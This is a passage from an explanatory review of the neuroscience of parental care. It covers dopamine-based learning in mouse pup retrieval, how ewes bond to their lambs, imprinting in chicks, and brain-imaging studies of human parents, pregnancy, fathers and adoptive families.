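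The same rule could change a cue that starts out unpleasant. Jamieson and Kohl note that pup distress calls can be aversive to virgin females, and that repeated exposure to pups weakens a pathway that carries this negative signal. In the worked example, a cry's value would still rise from −0.5 towards 1 if the mouse approached often enough and the cry kept leading to contact.

The brain must still identify contact as contact with a pup. The prediction error can't do this, because it depends on a reward signal that another circuit has already produced. Smell and the feel of the pup around the mouth are plausible cues, since both contribute to retrieval, but Xie and colleagues did not test which features of contact activate dopamine neurons. The Princeton neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. For pups, that value must also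 depend on the adult's state, since some virgin males attack a pup when they touch it.

It is uncertain whether contact is the rewarding event. Day and Shea consider three possibilities: the mother wants to get the pup into the nest so she can nurse and groom it, she wants contact with the pup, or she first wants contact and then, once holding the pup, wants to reach the nest. In Van Hemel's experiment, virgins preferred pups they could retrieve, but they could also touch those pups more freely, so the result doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. To test them, Day and Shea suggest interrupting retrieval at different steps or silencing dopamine neurons at each step.

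### Whether dopamine carries the error

Dopamine might control how much an animal learns from an event rather than signal whether the event was better or worse than expected. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) trained nine thirsty mice with a tone followed by sweetened water. In their model, the mice improve their actions directly, using a separate signal for how well they performed, and dopamine sets the size of each change. Dopamine would then act more like α than δ in the formula above.

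This model matched the mice's learning better than a version in which dopamine carried the error. The dopamine response to water also did not shrink significantly over 800 trials, even as the response to the tone grew. The response to pups does fall, so learning from water and learning from pups may work differently.

The findings on retrieval don't establish whether dopamine carries a prediction error or sets the learning rate. Dopamine responds less to expected pups and dips when a pup is missing, as an error signal should. But a surprising event is also a good time to learn faster, so a learning-rate signal could show a similar pattern. Silencing dopamine neurons should slow learning in either case. Increasing dopamine activity after both good and bad retrieval attempts would be a better test. If dopamine carries an error, the mice should repeat both kinds of attempt. If it sets the learning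 rate, they should learn more quickly to repeat the good attempts and avoid the bad ones.

Other models remain possible. Day and Shea discuss one called FLEX, in which the brain must also learn the timing between a cue and a reward, but nobody has tested it on maternal behavior. In another model, dopamine neurons signal whether a recent event caused a meaningful one. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed this model, told Mesa that Uchida's results do not completely rule it out.

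The cortex may also influence the expectations reflected in dopamine neurons' activity. Jamieson and Kohl describe a 2025 study by Tasaka and colleagues on the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region just above the eyes. Its excitatory projections help virgin female mice learn to care for pups, and they alter dopamine activity during care. The basic calculation could therefore be built into a simple circuit while the cortex supplies information about the situation, though this is still a hypothesis.

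### Why mothers need so little practice

The idea that pup contact trains retrieval fits virgins better than mothers. In *An accessory prefrontal cortex–thalamus circuit sculpts maternal behavior in virgin female mice*, ten virgins took an average of 402 seconds to retrieve all the pups on the first day, compared with 67 seconds for six mothers. By the third day, the virgins took 73 seconds. *Neuronal Properties in the Lateral Habenula and Adult–Newborn Interactions* likewise found that 11 virgin females retrieved pups more often and faster over seven exposures.

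The mothers may have practised with their own litters before the first test, but practice can't explain why females that first met pups in late pregnancy were already more parental than virgins. Hormones might make contact more rewarding, which would fit the higher rate of lever pressing in nursing mice. In the worked example, doubling the reward would double what a mouse learns from her first contact but would not make her approach the first pup any faster. A faster first approach requires either that pup cues already have some value or that the hypothalamus can start retrieval without learned values. Hypothalamic projections to the midbrain's dopamine neurons could provide some of that initial motivation.

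First-time mothers may still need to learn part of pup retrieval. In *The Lateral Habenula Is Necessary for Maternal Behavior*, Benedict, Cudmore and colleagues (2025) silenced the lateral habenula in mice with their first litters. This region responds to unpleasant events and missing rewards. Their statistical model suggests that silencing it prevented the mothers from learning to retrieve pups, rather than only impairing a skill they already had.

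## How a ewe bonds to her lamb and a chick to its mother

Unlike a mouse mother, which also retrieves other females' pups, a ewe nurses only her own lambs and butts away any other lamb that tries to suckle. According to Nowak (2021), mothers are more likely to bond with particular young in species where they raise only one or two at a time, the young can soon walk, and a mother might otherwise care for the wrong one.

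### How birth makes newborn lambs attractive

Amniotic fluid covers a newborn lamb. The smell of this fluid repels a ewe throughout pregnancy, then strongly attracts her around the time she gives birth. Keller and Lévy (2012), in *The main but not the accessory olfactory system*, describe how researchers tested this change without lambs, by letting ewes choose between two troughs of food, one contaminated with amniotic fluid. Ewes that had lost their sense of smell neither avoided the fluid nor clearly preferred it. Cutting the nerve from the vomeronasal organ had no effect, so ewes detect the fluid through the main olfactory system.

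Ewes that have just given birth are more attracted to a model lamb smeared with amniotic fluid than to the same model without it. Washing newborn lambs often disrupts care, especially in first-time mothers. These ewes therefore seem to respond to the fluid without having learned about it from earlier lambs, while experienced mothers can rely more on other cues. Lehrman's caution about calling a behavior unlearned applies here too, because every ewe was once surrounded by amniotic fluid herself and may have learned about it before birth.

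Estrogen rises shortly before birth, and the lamb stimulates the vagina and cervix as it passes through. *Mother-young relationships in sheep*, a review, explains that these two signals start maternal care by releasing oxytocin in the brain. In *Importance of progesterone and estrogen priming for the induction of maternal behavior*, Kendrick and Keverne (1991) tested hormones and stimulation separately. They removed ewes' ovaries, gave the ewes hormones, and stimulated the vagina and cervix of some for five minutes. In the table, "caring behavior" means licking, sniffing and approaching a lamb and making low-pitched bleats.

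| Treatment | Ewes that had given birth before | Ewes that had never given birth |
|---|---|---|
| Estrogen | No change | No change |
| Stimulation | No caring behavior | No caring behavior |
| Estrogen, then stimulation | Caring behavior, less aggression | Less aggression |
| Progesterone and estrogen | Less aggression, more sniffing | Less aggression, more sniffing |
| Progesterone and estrogen, then stimulation | More caring behavior than with estrogen and stimulation | No caring behavior |

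In experienced ewes, then, the hormones prepare the brain and the stimulation starts maternal care. None of the treatments made inexperienced ewes maternal, although ewes do care for their first lambs after a natural birth. Labor must provide something the experiment did not, perhaps longer or stronger stimulation.

Stimulation also works on ewes that already have a lamb. In the lecture *Getting to know you*, Kendrick says that farmers who wanted a ewe to foster an orphan used to restrain her for three to five days until she tolerated the lamb. Kendrick's team found that two minutes of manual stimulation made 80% of ewes accept an orphan immediately, up to 48 hours after giving birth. The ewes did not reject their own lambs, and they treated the orphan as if they had just given birth to it.

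### How a ewe learns the smell of her own lamb

A ewe that has just given birth will accept any newborn lamb, but she soon becomes selective. Estimates of how soon vary. Half an hour after birth, 33 of 51 ewes in *Maternal experience influences the establishment of visual/auditory, but not olfactory recognition* (Keller, Meurisse and colleagues, 2003) were already selective about which lamb they let suckle. *Formation of olfactory memories mediated by nitric oxide* (Kendrick, Guevara-Guzman and colleagues, 1997) found that ewes learn their lambs' smells within two hours, while the review *Neurophysiological Mechanisms of Cow–Calf Bonding in Buffalo and Other Farm Animals* gives two to four hours.

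Ewes without a sense of smell nurse strange lambs as readily as their own. According to Kendrick, they can still tell their own lambs from others by voice or face. So a ewe can know which lamb is hers yet care for others too, and only recognition by smell seems to make her reject them.

A virgin mouse learns to respond to a cry that she used to ignore, whereas a new mother ewe starts out accepting every newborn and becomes more selective as she learns. It isn't clear whether her own lamb's smell also becomes more attractive to her or only prevents the rejection that other lambs' smells now provoke.

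If someone removes one of a ewe's twins before she has memorized its smell, she later rejects it, even though it is her own lamb and even if it has drunk only her milk.

A lamb's smell is also complicated. Keller and Lévy describe a study that found 133 volatile compounds in the wool of Döhne Merino lambs. The mixtures were very similar in twins but differed between unrelated lambs. The researchers tried to imitate the smells of ewes' own lambs, sprayed the imitations onto jackets and put the jackets on strange lambs. The ewes still rejected the lambs. Perfuming a ewe's own lamb and then a strange lamb with the same scent didn't make her accept the strange lamb either.

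Kendrick concludes from the perfume experiment that the brain treats biological smells differently from other smells. That may be true, but the strange lamb still had its own smell, which could have been enough for the ewe to reject it. The jacket experiment has the same problem.

The smell a ewe has to remember also changes. Viviers, Burger and colleagues found in *Temporal changes in the neonatal recognition cue of Dohne Merino lambs* that the compounds in a lamb's wool change over at least its first 100 days. A ewe that kept only her first memory might eventually reject her own lamb, so she probably updates that memory as the lamb grows.

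### What changes in the ewe's brain

Smell information first reaches the brain in the olfactory bulb, and neurons called mitral cells carry it onward. Kendrick, Levy and Keverne (1992), in *Changes in the sensory processing of olfactory signals induced by birth in sheep*, recorded these cells before and after ewes gave birth. During pregnancy, the cells responded to food but not to lambs. After birth, many more responded to lamb smells, and Kendrick reports that nearly 60% responded most strongly to lambs. Far fewer responded more strongly to the ewe's own lamb than to other lambs.

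Birth makes the olfactory bulb more responsive to lambs in general, and a few of its cells come to distinguish one lamb from the rest. Mitral cells release glutamate, which excites neighbouring granule cells, which then release GABA that inhibits the mitral cells. Once a ewe has bonded with her lamb, that lamb's smell increases the release of both chemicals, but the smell of a strange lamb does not.

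Keller and Lévy suggest that the additional GABA inhibits most mitral cells but spares those that respond to the familiar lamb, so its smell stands out more. Blocking one type of GABA receptor in the bulb stops a ewe from recognizing a lamb she has already learned. This is only moderate evidence for their explanation, because the drug may instead have made all smells harder to distinguish.

Noradrenaline, a chemical that helps regulate arousal and learning, also rises sharply in the olfactory bulb while the ewe learns her lamb's smell. Destroying the fibres that supply it, or blocking some of its receptors there, reduces the number of ewes that remember the smell but does not disrupt their care. Like oxytocin in the mouse auditory cortex, noradrenaline can help the brain learn at the right time without carrying information about which lamb is present.

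The amygdala is also necessary for this learning. Keller, Perrin and colleagues (2004), in *Cortical and medial amygdala are both involved in the formation of olfactory offspring memory*, temporarily inactivated parts of it with the anaesthetic lidocaine during the first eight hours after birth. Inactivating either the medial or the cortical nucleus prevented ewes from learning to tell their own lamb from an unfamiliar one, so they let both suckle. Neither inactivating the basolateral nucleus nor infusing artificial cerebrospinal fluid impaired learning. Further tests indicated that the ewes could still smell normally and recall existing memories.

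This is stronger evidence than the recordings, because the researchers changed what the ewes learned and the effect depended on the nucleus. It also supports the idea that new mothers accept lambs by default, since ewes without the memory were still willing to nurse but were no longer selective.

Information about the lamb's smell travels from the amygdala to the MPOA. Normal care in sheep also depends on the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, and Jamieson and Kohl note that temporarily inactivating it impairs both the start and the continuation of care. One part of this region makes female mice attack pups, but the sheep experiments may have affected different neurons.

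The learned smell probably influences the drive to nurse through this route from the amygdala to the MPOA. Nobody has yet shown which connections change so that a ewe lets one lamb suckle and rejects another based on their smell.

The ewe's memory of her lamb depends on fewer brain regions once it is established. According to Kendrick (2005), forming the memory requires the olfactory bulb, the hippocampus, and the piriform and entorhinal cortices. After about eight hours, only the bulb and the piriform cortex seem important for recalling it.

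Ewes also learn to recognize their lambs from a distance by sight and sound, since a lamb's smell is useful only within about 25 centimetres. *The Effect of Environment and Husbandry Practices on Sheep Welfare* reports that they can do this about 12 hours after birth. Within three days, ewes rely mainly on sight and sound for recognition, but smell still largely determines which lamb may nurse. Ewes that can't smell also learn their lambs' faces and voices, so this learning doesn't require remembering the lambs' smell.

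### Imprinting in chicks

Soon after hatching, a chick follows its mother and learns to recognize her, which biologists call filial imprinting. This is attachment to a parent, not parental care, and the two may not use the same circuits. Imprinting is still relevant because a chick inherits a tendency to follow its mother but has to learn which hen she is. Researchers can also hatch chicks in the dark and control everything they see, which is much harder with a mammal old enough to be a parent.

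Konrad Lorenz made imprinting famous in the 1930s, partly through young geese that followed him as if he were their mother. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* notes that Douglas Spalding had described the behavior in the 19th century. Imprinting happens during a sensitive period, a limited time when an animal easily learns an attachment or preference. In domestic chicks, this period usually lasts from about the first to the third day after hatching.

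*Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews decades of experiments in which chicks imprinted on either a red box or a blue cylinder, each rotating and lit from inside. Researchers later gave each chick a choice between the two. The chick's preference score is its movement toward the familiar object as a percentage of its total movement toward both objects, so 50 means no preference.

Fifteen minutes of exposure to one object gave chicks a preference for it that lasted at least two days. An hour produced about the same preference score, but the preference was harder to change when chicks met the other object the next day. Chicks with similar scores can therefore differ in how firmly they have learned.

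Learning to recognize an individual takes longer. After four 50-minute sessions with a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild relative of the domestic chicken, chicks preferred it to another with similar plumage. Chicks must also learn that the front and side views of a hen belong to the same animal. In another experiment, researchers alternately showed chicks two views of a model hen. Chicks that saw the views alternate faster later had more trouble learning to tell them apart, which suggests that they had grouped the views as one object.

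Early in imprinting, chicks briefly prefer an object slightly different from the one they have seen. This may encourage them to look at their mother from new angles. Young birds can also learn abstract relations. Ducklings that had imprinted on two objects of the same shape later preferred a matching pair to a pair that didn't match. Both pairs were new to them, so they must have learned the relation between the original objects as well as what they looked like.

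### Where the chick stores what it has learned

Cambridge neuroscientist Gabriel Horn and his colleagues traced imprinting to a brain region called the intermediate and medial mesopallium, or IMM. It makes up about 3% of the volume of the telencephalon, the main part of the forebrain, according to *Molecular mechanisms of memory in imprinting*. The team first noticed the IMM because it made more RNA in chicks that had learned more about the object they were imprinting on.

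Removing the IMM on both sides of the brain before training prevents imprinting. Damaging it less than three hours after training disrupts what the chick has learned, according to *Mapping the Neural Substrates of Recent and Remote Visual Imprinting Memory*. Recordings fit these results. A day after chicks trained with the box or the cylinder, more sites in their IMM responded to the training object than in untrained chicks, but responses to the other object had not increased.

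In a more direct test, researchers stimulated the IMM electrically for a total of five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 pulses per second. They then showed the chicks lights flashing at the two rates. The chicks approached the light flashing at the rate of their own stimulation, although they had never seen it before. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain had no such effect.

This experiment is evidence that activity in the IMM can determine what a chick approaches, even if no object caused the activity. But a flash rate is much simpler than a hen's appearance, so it doesn't show how the IMM represents a mother.

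The memory also needs time and sleep to become stable. In one experiment, some chicks rested from 5 to 11 hours after training began and were then disturbed for six hours, while others were disturbed first and rested afterwards. The chicks that rested first ended with an average preference score of 84.8. The others averaged 56.2, which did not clearly show imprinting. About a day after training, a second memory store outside the IMM can support recognition by itself. Researchers have proposed several locations for it but have not confirmed any.

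### The unlearned preference for a head and neck

Chicks imprint on boxes, but they find some objects more attractive than others. In the 1980s, Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn gave chicks raised in the dark a choice between a stuffed jungle fowl and an artificial object such as a red box. The chicks had seen neither before, but they came to prefer the fowl. They also preferred an intact fowl to one the experimenters had cut up and jumbled, unless the jumbled one still had an intact head and neck.

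The preference is therefore for a head and neck rather than a whole hen, and the head and neck don't have to be a chicken's. McCabe notes that chicks will also approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator.

The preference does not appear if chicks sit quietly in a dark incubator, but putting them in a running wheel is enough to bring it out. Chicks thus need some stimulation but don't need to see a hen or anything like one. This comes close to meeting Lehrman's demand that researchers specify which experience an animal lacked.

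The unlearned preference for a head and neck also depends on different mechanisms from the learned preference. Johnson and Horn found that chicks without an IMM still preferred a hen to a box but could not learn to recognize an individual hen. A toxin that damages noradrenaline neurons impaired imprinting but did not affect the unlearned preference. Similarly, disrupting noradrenaline in the olfactory bulb of ewes impaired their memory of a lamb but not their care for it.

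Johnson and the psychologist John Morton explained these findings with a two-process account, which they also applied to how human infants learn about faces. In the first process, which they called Conspec, crude information about what members of the species look like directs the young animal's attention toward anything that fits. Through the second, Conlern, the animal learns the features of whatever it is attending to. A chick drawn to a hen by her head and neck will also see and learn her colours, markings and movements.

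On this account, the genome only needs to make the chick look at the right object while the learning system is active. It doesn't need to specify where in the brain the memory of the mother will form or what it will contain. The account explains less about why the chick then follows the object it has learned. Exposure alone can be enough for imprinting, so the chick may not need a separate reward like the one mice seem to get from contact with a pup. Instead, the learning system might already be connected to the circuits for following, so that the chick approaches whatever object it learns during the sensitive period. The experiment with electrical stimulation fits this idea but doesn't establish it.

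Chicks readily imprint on a box without a head, so Conspec isn't necessary for imprinting, though it makes a good choice more likely when several objects are available.

Researchers have since found other unlearned preferences that could help. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* lists preferences for face-like patterns, objects that move by themselves, and red, a common color on chickens' heads. Chicks also prefer "biological motion", the way animals move, even when a film shows it only as a few points of light. The study links the preferences for motion to the septum and related areas, which contribute to social behavior.

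The preference for biological motion, like the one for a head and neck, can depend on seeing something that doesn't resemble a hen. *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference* describes an experiment in which day-old chicks watched films of moving points of light. The chicks developed a preference for biological motion even if the points had not moved like an animal. Watching movement may activate the preference without determining which kind of motion the chicks prefer.

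### The hormone that opens the sensitive period

A thyroid hormone called T3 largely determines when chicks can imprint. *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching impeded the filial imprinting* explains that T3 in the brain begins to rise on day 15 of development and peaks just before hatching, around day 21. Imprinting then raises it again. Cells in the brain's blood vessels produce more of the enzyme that makes T3, and the hormone flows quickly into brain regions involved in learning. Chicks don't imprint if researchers block this inflow.

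Chicks that are four to six days old usually can't imprint. *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that injecting the thyroid hormone T3 into the bloodstream or directly into the IMM lets them imprint about 30 minutes later. The effect of the IMM injection suggests that the hormone acts on the learning system itself rather than just making the chick more active.

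But T3 can't be the only control on the sensitive period. McCabe notes that extra thyroid hormone does not extend the period beyond about ten days after hatching. Drugs that alter GABA signalling in the IMM can also suppress imprinting on the first day or extend the sensitive period on the fourth day.

Giving birth opens a sensitive period in ewes too. Manual stimulation can reopen it for a second lamb, much as T3 can for an older chick. In both species, the timing depends on a signal in the body that normally coincides with the arrival of the right object.

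### How these systems fail, and why they seldom do in nature

Experimenters and farmers can get either animal to bond with something other than its mother or offspring by presenting the substitute at the right time. Chicks follow boxes and cylinders, Lorenz's geese followed him, and ewes foster orphans after two minutes of stimulation. In each case, the learning system works normally but is given the wrong target.

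In nature, a chick usually hatches beneath its mother. She is likely to be the first large moving animal it sees, she has the right kind of head and neck, and she calls to it. Recordings of a hen's call make visual imprinting more effective in the laboratory, so the call probably also helps in the nest. The head of another animal, such as a polecat, might attract a chick too, but the chick is unlikely to see one when it hatches.

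Just after a ewe gives birth, the lamb within reach is almost always her own, and it is still wet with amniotic fluid. None of these cues would be reliable alone. Other newborn lambs are also covered in the fluid, for example, and mating stimulates the vagina and cervix as birth does, though less intensely. Mistakes should be most likely when two ewes give birth close together, because each might find the other's lamb within reach while she is still willing to accept any newborn.

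An animal's surroundings supply information that its genome would otherwise have to encode. A ewe's genes, for example, only have to make her learn the smell of whichever newborn is close to her immediately after birth. This works only if her surroundings stay much like those of her ancestors. A chick hatched in a laboratory incubator has no hen beside it, and its learning system can't detect that something is wrong.

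A chick that first imprints on an artificial object may still be able to form a lasting attachment to a live hen. The study on biological motion argues that a chick's first imprinting leaves it ready to imprint again for longer than researchers used to think, and thyroid hormone may also make chicks better at recognizing living things.

A more exact unlearned preference would not necessarily be better. McCabe points out that chicks attracted only to one individual would be in trouble if it were absent. The brain may also be able to build only limited detail into such a preference before the chick has seen anything.

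## How human parents respond to infants

Adults often find an unfamiliar baby appealing. Parents also become attached to a particular child, as a ewe does to her lamb, and want that child to do well even after growing up and moving away. These parts of parental care may depend on different brain processes, and the evidence about them is much weaker than the evidence from mice.

Researchers can't silence chosen neurons in healthy people, so they mostly use functional MRI (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds, or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. MEG can time a response to within milliseconds but is poor at detecting activity in deep structures such as the hypothalamus. Both methods can show brain activity when someone sees a baby, but not whether care depends on that activity.

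A few experiments test interventions. Bos, Spencer and Montoya, for example, gave 23 women without children an oxytocin nasal spray and measured their brains' responses to infant faces. This method can test whether oxytocin changes the response, but it can't identify which neurons are responsible.

### Lorenz's baby schema

In 1943, Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain infant features trigger an innate releasing mechanism for care. He called these features the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema. They include a large head, a high forehead, big eyes, chubby cheeks, a small nose and mouth, and a plump body with short limbs. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* notes that Lorenz based the idea on visual inspection and made no systematic measurements.

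*Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies* describes a 1977 experiment in which Sternglanz and colleagues varied the size and position of facial features. People found baby faces most attractive when they had large eyes, a large forehead and a small chin.

Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009), in *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*, made more realistic pictures. They measured the faces of 40 infants, then edited photographs of 17 of them to exaggerate or reduce the baby schema, keeping each feature within the normal range. In an earlier study, 122 students found the exaggerated faces cuter, and the faces made them more willing to look after the infants.

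The team then showed the pictures to 16 women without children during fMRI. The nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to the exaggerated faces than to the unaltered or reduced ones, and its responses to those two did not differ significantly. Editing alone can't explain the result, because the altered faces as a group did not produce a different response from the unaltered ones. But the women rated each face for cuteness during the scan, so some of the activity may reflect that judgment rather than an urge to provide care.

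The experiment is good evidence that the shape of an infant's face affects how adults respond, but it doesn't show that the response is innate. All 16 women had looked after children or had younger siblings, and they had presumably seen many cute babies in films and advertisements. Glocker and colleagues cite evidence that infants respond to the baby schema by four months. This makes an inborn bias more plausible, although even a four-month-old has seen many faces.

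*Personality descriptions influence perceived cuteness of children and nurturing motivation toward them* found that what people are told about a child's personality affects how cute they find its face and how motivated they are to care for it. The same paper cites research in which mothers of infants with a cleft lip were less responsive to them. If the face itself causes this difference, the baby schema still matters to parents who know their child well. But a cleft lip can also make feeding harder and cause parents stress, which could explain the difference instead.

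### A fast response to infant faces

Kringelbach, Lehtonen and colleagues (2008), in *A Specific and Rapid Neural Signature for Parental Instinct*, used MEG to measure how quickly the brain distinguishes infant faces from adult faces. Twelve adults, nine of whom had no children, watched a small red cross and pressed a button when it turned green. Between colour changes, faces appeared for 300 milliseconds, which the participants had to ignore. The researchers showed the faces of 13 infants and 13 adults, and matched the two sets for emotional expression, attractiveness, size and brightness.

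About 130 milliseconds after an infant's face appeared, activity rose in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, part of a frontal region involved in reward. Adult faces did not have this effect. A face-processing area in the fusiform gyrus responded to both kinds of face but did not distinguish them until about 165 milliseconds. Excluding the three participants who were parents did not change the results.

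This timing suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex influences how the fusiform gyrus processes an infant's face. Glocker and colleagues proposed a different sequence, in which the fusiform gyrus recognizes the baby schema and passes the information to the nucleus accumbens. Both could happen, but neither study tested whether one region's activity causes the other's.

Kringelbach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the response is innate, despite the title of their paper. The response is probably too fast to be a conscious judgment, but people also recognize learned things quickly. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* (Young, Parsons and colleagues, 2015) reported a similarly rapid distinction between infant and adult voices, which may also be partly learned.

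A newer study did not find the early difference for faces. In *Selective attenuation of neural responses to own infant's face in early motherhood*, Vuoriainen, Astikainen and colleagues (2026) recorded neural responses in 16 first-time mothers when their infants were about 7 months old and again at about 13 months. The orbitofrontal cortex's response at around 140 milliseconds did not differ significantly between the faces of a mother's own infant, an unfamiliar infant and an unfamiliar woman.

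The researchers note that the faces they showed all had neutral expressions, and that parents may respond differently from people without children. Each mother also saw the same three photographs 100 times per session, which could have weakened her initial reaction. Both studies had small samples and either could be misleading, so the early orbitofrontal response is not yet well established.

### How parents respond to their own child

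Researchers usually study attachment to a particular child by comparing a parent's responses to their own infant and to an unfamiliar one. *Neural pathways of maternal responding* combined nine such studies with 147 participants. Seeing their own child activated mothers' amygdala, thalamus and caudate, among other regions. The analysis did not correct for the number of brain locations it tested, so some of these results could be false positives.

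In the MEG study by Vuoriainen and colleagues, the mothers' fusiform gyrus responded more strongly to their own infants than to unfamiliar ones, but only later, between about 250 and 600 milliseconds. This later response probably reflects attention to something important. The difference had disappeared by the second session.

The mothers had not necessarily become less attached. They still rated their own infant's face more positively than the others, and perhaps a familiar child demands less attention. The researchers also used the same photograph in both sessions, so in the second each mother saw her child as it had looked six months earlier.

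Parents' stronger response to their own child could be specific to that child, or it could occur with any familiar and loved person. In *My Baby Versus the World*, Newsome, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities by showing 32 first-time fathers silent video clips of their own infant, an unfamiliar infant, their partner during pregnancy and an unfamiliar pregnant woman. Several regions responded more to the fathers' own infant than to the unfamiliar one, including the orbitofrontal cortex and the precuneus, an area at the back of the brain involved in thinking about oneself and other people. Only the precuneus responded more to their own infant than to their partner.

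Fathers who reported stronger bonds with their infants also had stronger responses in the precuneus, which fits the idea that the precuneus contributes to attachment. But in the comparison with partners, the clips of partners came from a discussion of a conflict that the couple had filmed months earlier, while the clips of infants showed them in a highchair during a temperament test. The precuneus may have responded to these differences rather than to what is special about one's own child.

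Newsome and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Bortolini and colleagues that includes 17 studies of people viewing their own infants and 14 of people viewing their romantic partners. Both sets of studies found activity in similar regions, including the MPOA. The MPOA activity parallels the findings in mice, but fMRI can't show whether it comes from neurons like the ones that produce parental care in those animals.

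### How pregnancy changes the brain

The best human evidence on pregnancy comes from studies that scan women before they conceive. *The effects of a second pregnancy on women's brain structure and function* (Straathof, Halmans and colleagues, 2026) followed 40 women through a first pregnancy, 30 through a second, and 40 women who did not have children. In the affected areas, cortical volume typically fell by 3.1% during a first pregnancy and 2.8% during a second. The changes covered a 79% larger area in first pregnancies.

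These changes were so consistent that a statistical classifier could use them to distinguish, with 94% accuracy, women who had been through a first pregnancy from women who had not been pregnant. Volumes had partly recovered by the later scans but were still below their original levels. *Brain plasticity in pregnancy and the postpartum period* describes earlier work in which reductions lasted at least two years and overlapped with regions that respond to a mother's own baby.

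A smaller volume does not necessarily mean that neurons have died or that the brain works less well. In Straathof and colleagues' study, women with larger reductions tended to report stronger attachment to their infants, especially after a first pregnancy. *Mapping the effects of pregnancy on resting state brain activity* found that the changes correlated mainly with the hormone estradiol in the last third of pregnancy, not with stress or sleep.

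In mice, deleting the estrogen receptor from galanin neurons showed that estradiol helps prepare these neurons for parental care. Nobody has done a comparable experiment in humans, so it is unclear whether the volume changes contribute to attachment or only accompany hormonal changes that affect it in some other way.

Scanning women whose female partners are pregnant could separate the effects of pregnancy from those of becoming a parent. If their brains did not lose volume as pregnant women's brains do, pregnancy itself would be the more likely cause. If they still became attached to their children without losing this volume, attachment could not depend on the loss.

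### How fathers' brains differ with caregiving

Fathers' brains may also change, though the evidence is less consistent. Daneshnia, Losse and colleagues (2026), in *The paternal brain*, scanned 25 fathers in the week after their child's birth and five more times over the next 24 weeks. Grey matter decreased in many regions, mostly in the first six weeks, and later increased in parts of the frontal cortex and cerebellum. The study didn't scan the fathers before the birth or compare them with men without newborns, so it is hard to know how much of the change was due to fatherhood rather than, for example, lost sleep.

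Earlier studies had conflicting results for deeper structures. One followed 16 fathers and found increases in the hypothalamus and amygdala, while two others, with 38 and 40 fathers, found no change in such structures.

*Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences* (Abraham, Hendler and colleagues, 2014) compared 89 first-time parents in three groups: mothers who were primary caregivers, their male counterparts who were secondary caregivers, and gay fathers who were primary caregivers with no mother involved. During fMRI, the parents watched videos of themselves with their babies and of other parents with theirs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Caring for a baby changes a man's brain, study shows* (2014).

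The mothers had more activity in regions that process emotion, including the amygdala. The secondary-caregiving fathers had more activity in cortical regions involved in understanding other people, such as the superior temporal sulcus. In the primary-caregiving fathers, the amygdala was about as active as in the mothers, and the superior temporal sulcus about as active as in the other fathers. Among all the fathers, those who spent more time on childcare had more closely coordinated activity in the two regions.

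Pregnancy therefore isn't necessary for a strong amygdala response to one's infant. The study is weaker evidence that caregiving causes this response, because the team did not scan the men before they became fathers and the two groups differed in more than how much care they provided. Men whose brains already respond strongly to infants may choose to spend more time with them. In *Fathers' involvement in early childcare is associated with amygdala resting-state connectivity*, Horstman, Riem and colleagues found a related correlation in a larger group of expectant and new fathers, but their study leaves the same uncertainty about cause and effect.

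### What adoption, stepfamilies and pets suggest

Some of the primary-caregiving fathers were genetically related to their child and others had adopted. Abraham and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in behavior, oxytocin levels or brain activity, according to *Disentangling the Effect of Sex and Caregiving Role* (Giannotti, Gemignani and colleagues, 2022). The groups may have been too small to reveal a modest difference, and Giannotti and colleagues knew of no other brain study of male same-sex parents.

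Foster care provides similar evidence. Vuoriainen and colleagues cite a study by Bick and colleagues in which foster mothers' brains responded more strongly to their foster infants than to unfamiliar infants, both within two months of the child's arrival and about three months later.

People love adopted children, which would be hard to explain if parental love depended on detecting shared genes. It is much easier to explain if infant features attract an adult's attention and attachment then grows through contact and time. *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents* (Hamilton, Cheng and Powell, 2007) found that two-parent adoptive families in the United States gave their children about as much time and as many resources as two-parent biological families did, after accounting for differences such as income.

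Kinship may still influence care. Adoptive parents have usually wanted a child for a long time, and agencies screen them, so they are not typical of adults who raise unrelated children. In the 1980s, the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson reported that stepparents in North America killed young children at many times the rate of genetic parents. Most stepparents never harm a child, and researchers still dispute how large the difference is and how much of it comes from other problems in stepfamilies.

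Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster (2007) found in *Confidence of Paternity, Divorce, and Investment in Children by Albuquerque Men* that men were more likely to divorce a woman if they doubted they were her child's father. These men were also less involved with the child on two of three measures, although they spent as much time alone with the child as other men did.

Neither finding requires the brain to detect genes. A stepparent often meets a child after infancy and may want a relationship with the child's parent more than one with the child. A man who doubts his paternity is responding to a belief, which could be wrong. Natural selection can favour care for relatives through cues that usually accompany kinship. For example, recent mating leads a male mouse to spare even unrelated pups. In humans, those cues probably include early contact with a child and what people believe about the child.

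Pets are a more extreme case because they are not human. *Pet Face* connects people's affection for animals partly to the baby schema, because people tend to prefer animals with infant-like faces. In *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies*, looking at one babyish face for a while changed how babyish the next one seemed, even when one face was a puppy's and the other a human baby's. This supports the link by suggesting that the brain processes some of the same features in both species.

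*Neural systems and hormones mediating attraction to infant and child faces* includes a study in which Stoeckel and colleagues showed 14 mothers pictures of children and dogs. Pictures of a mother's own child and her own dog both activated regions involved in emotion and reward, but only those of the child activated a midbrain area that contains many dopamine neurons. Affection for a pet may use only part of the system for parental care. People also love adult dogs that don't look like babies, so companionship must matter too.

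### Wanting a child to do well

Nearly all these experiments measure how adults react to an infant they can see or hear. They provide fairly good evidence that adults respond to infant features and some evidence of attachment to a particular child, but they don't test whether a parent wants the child to do well.

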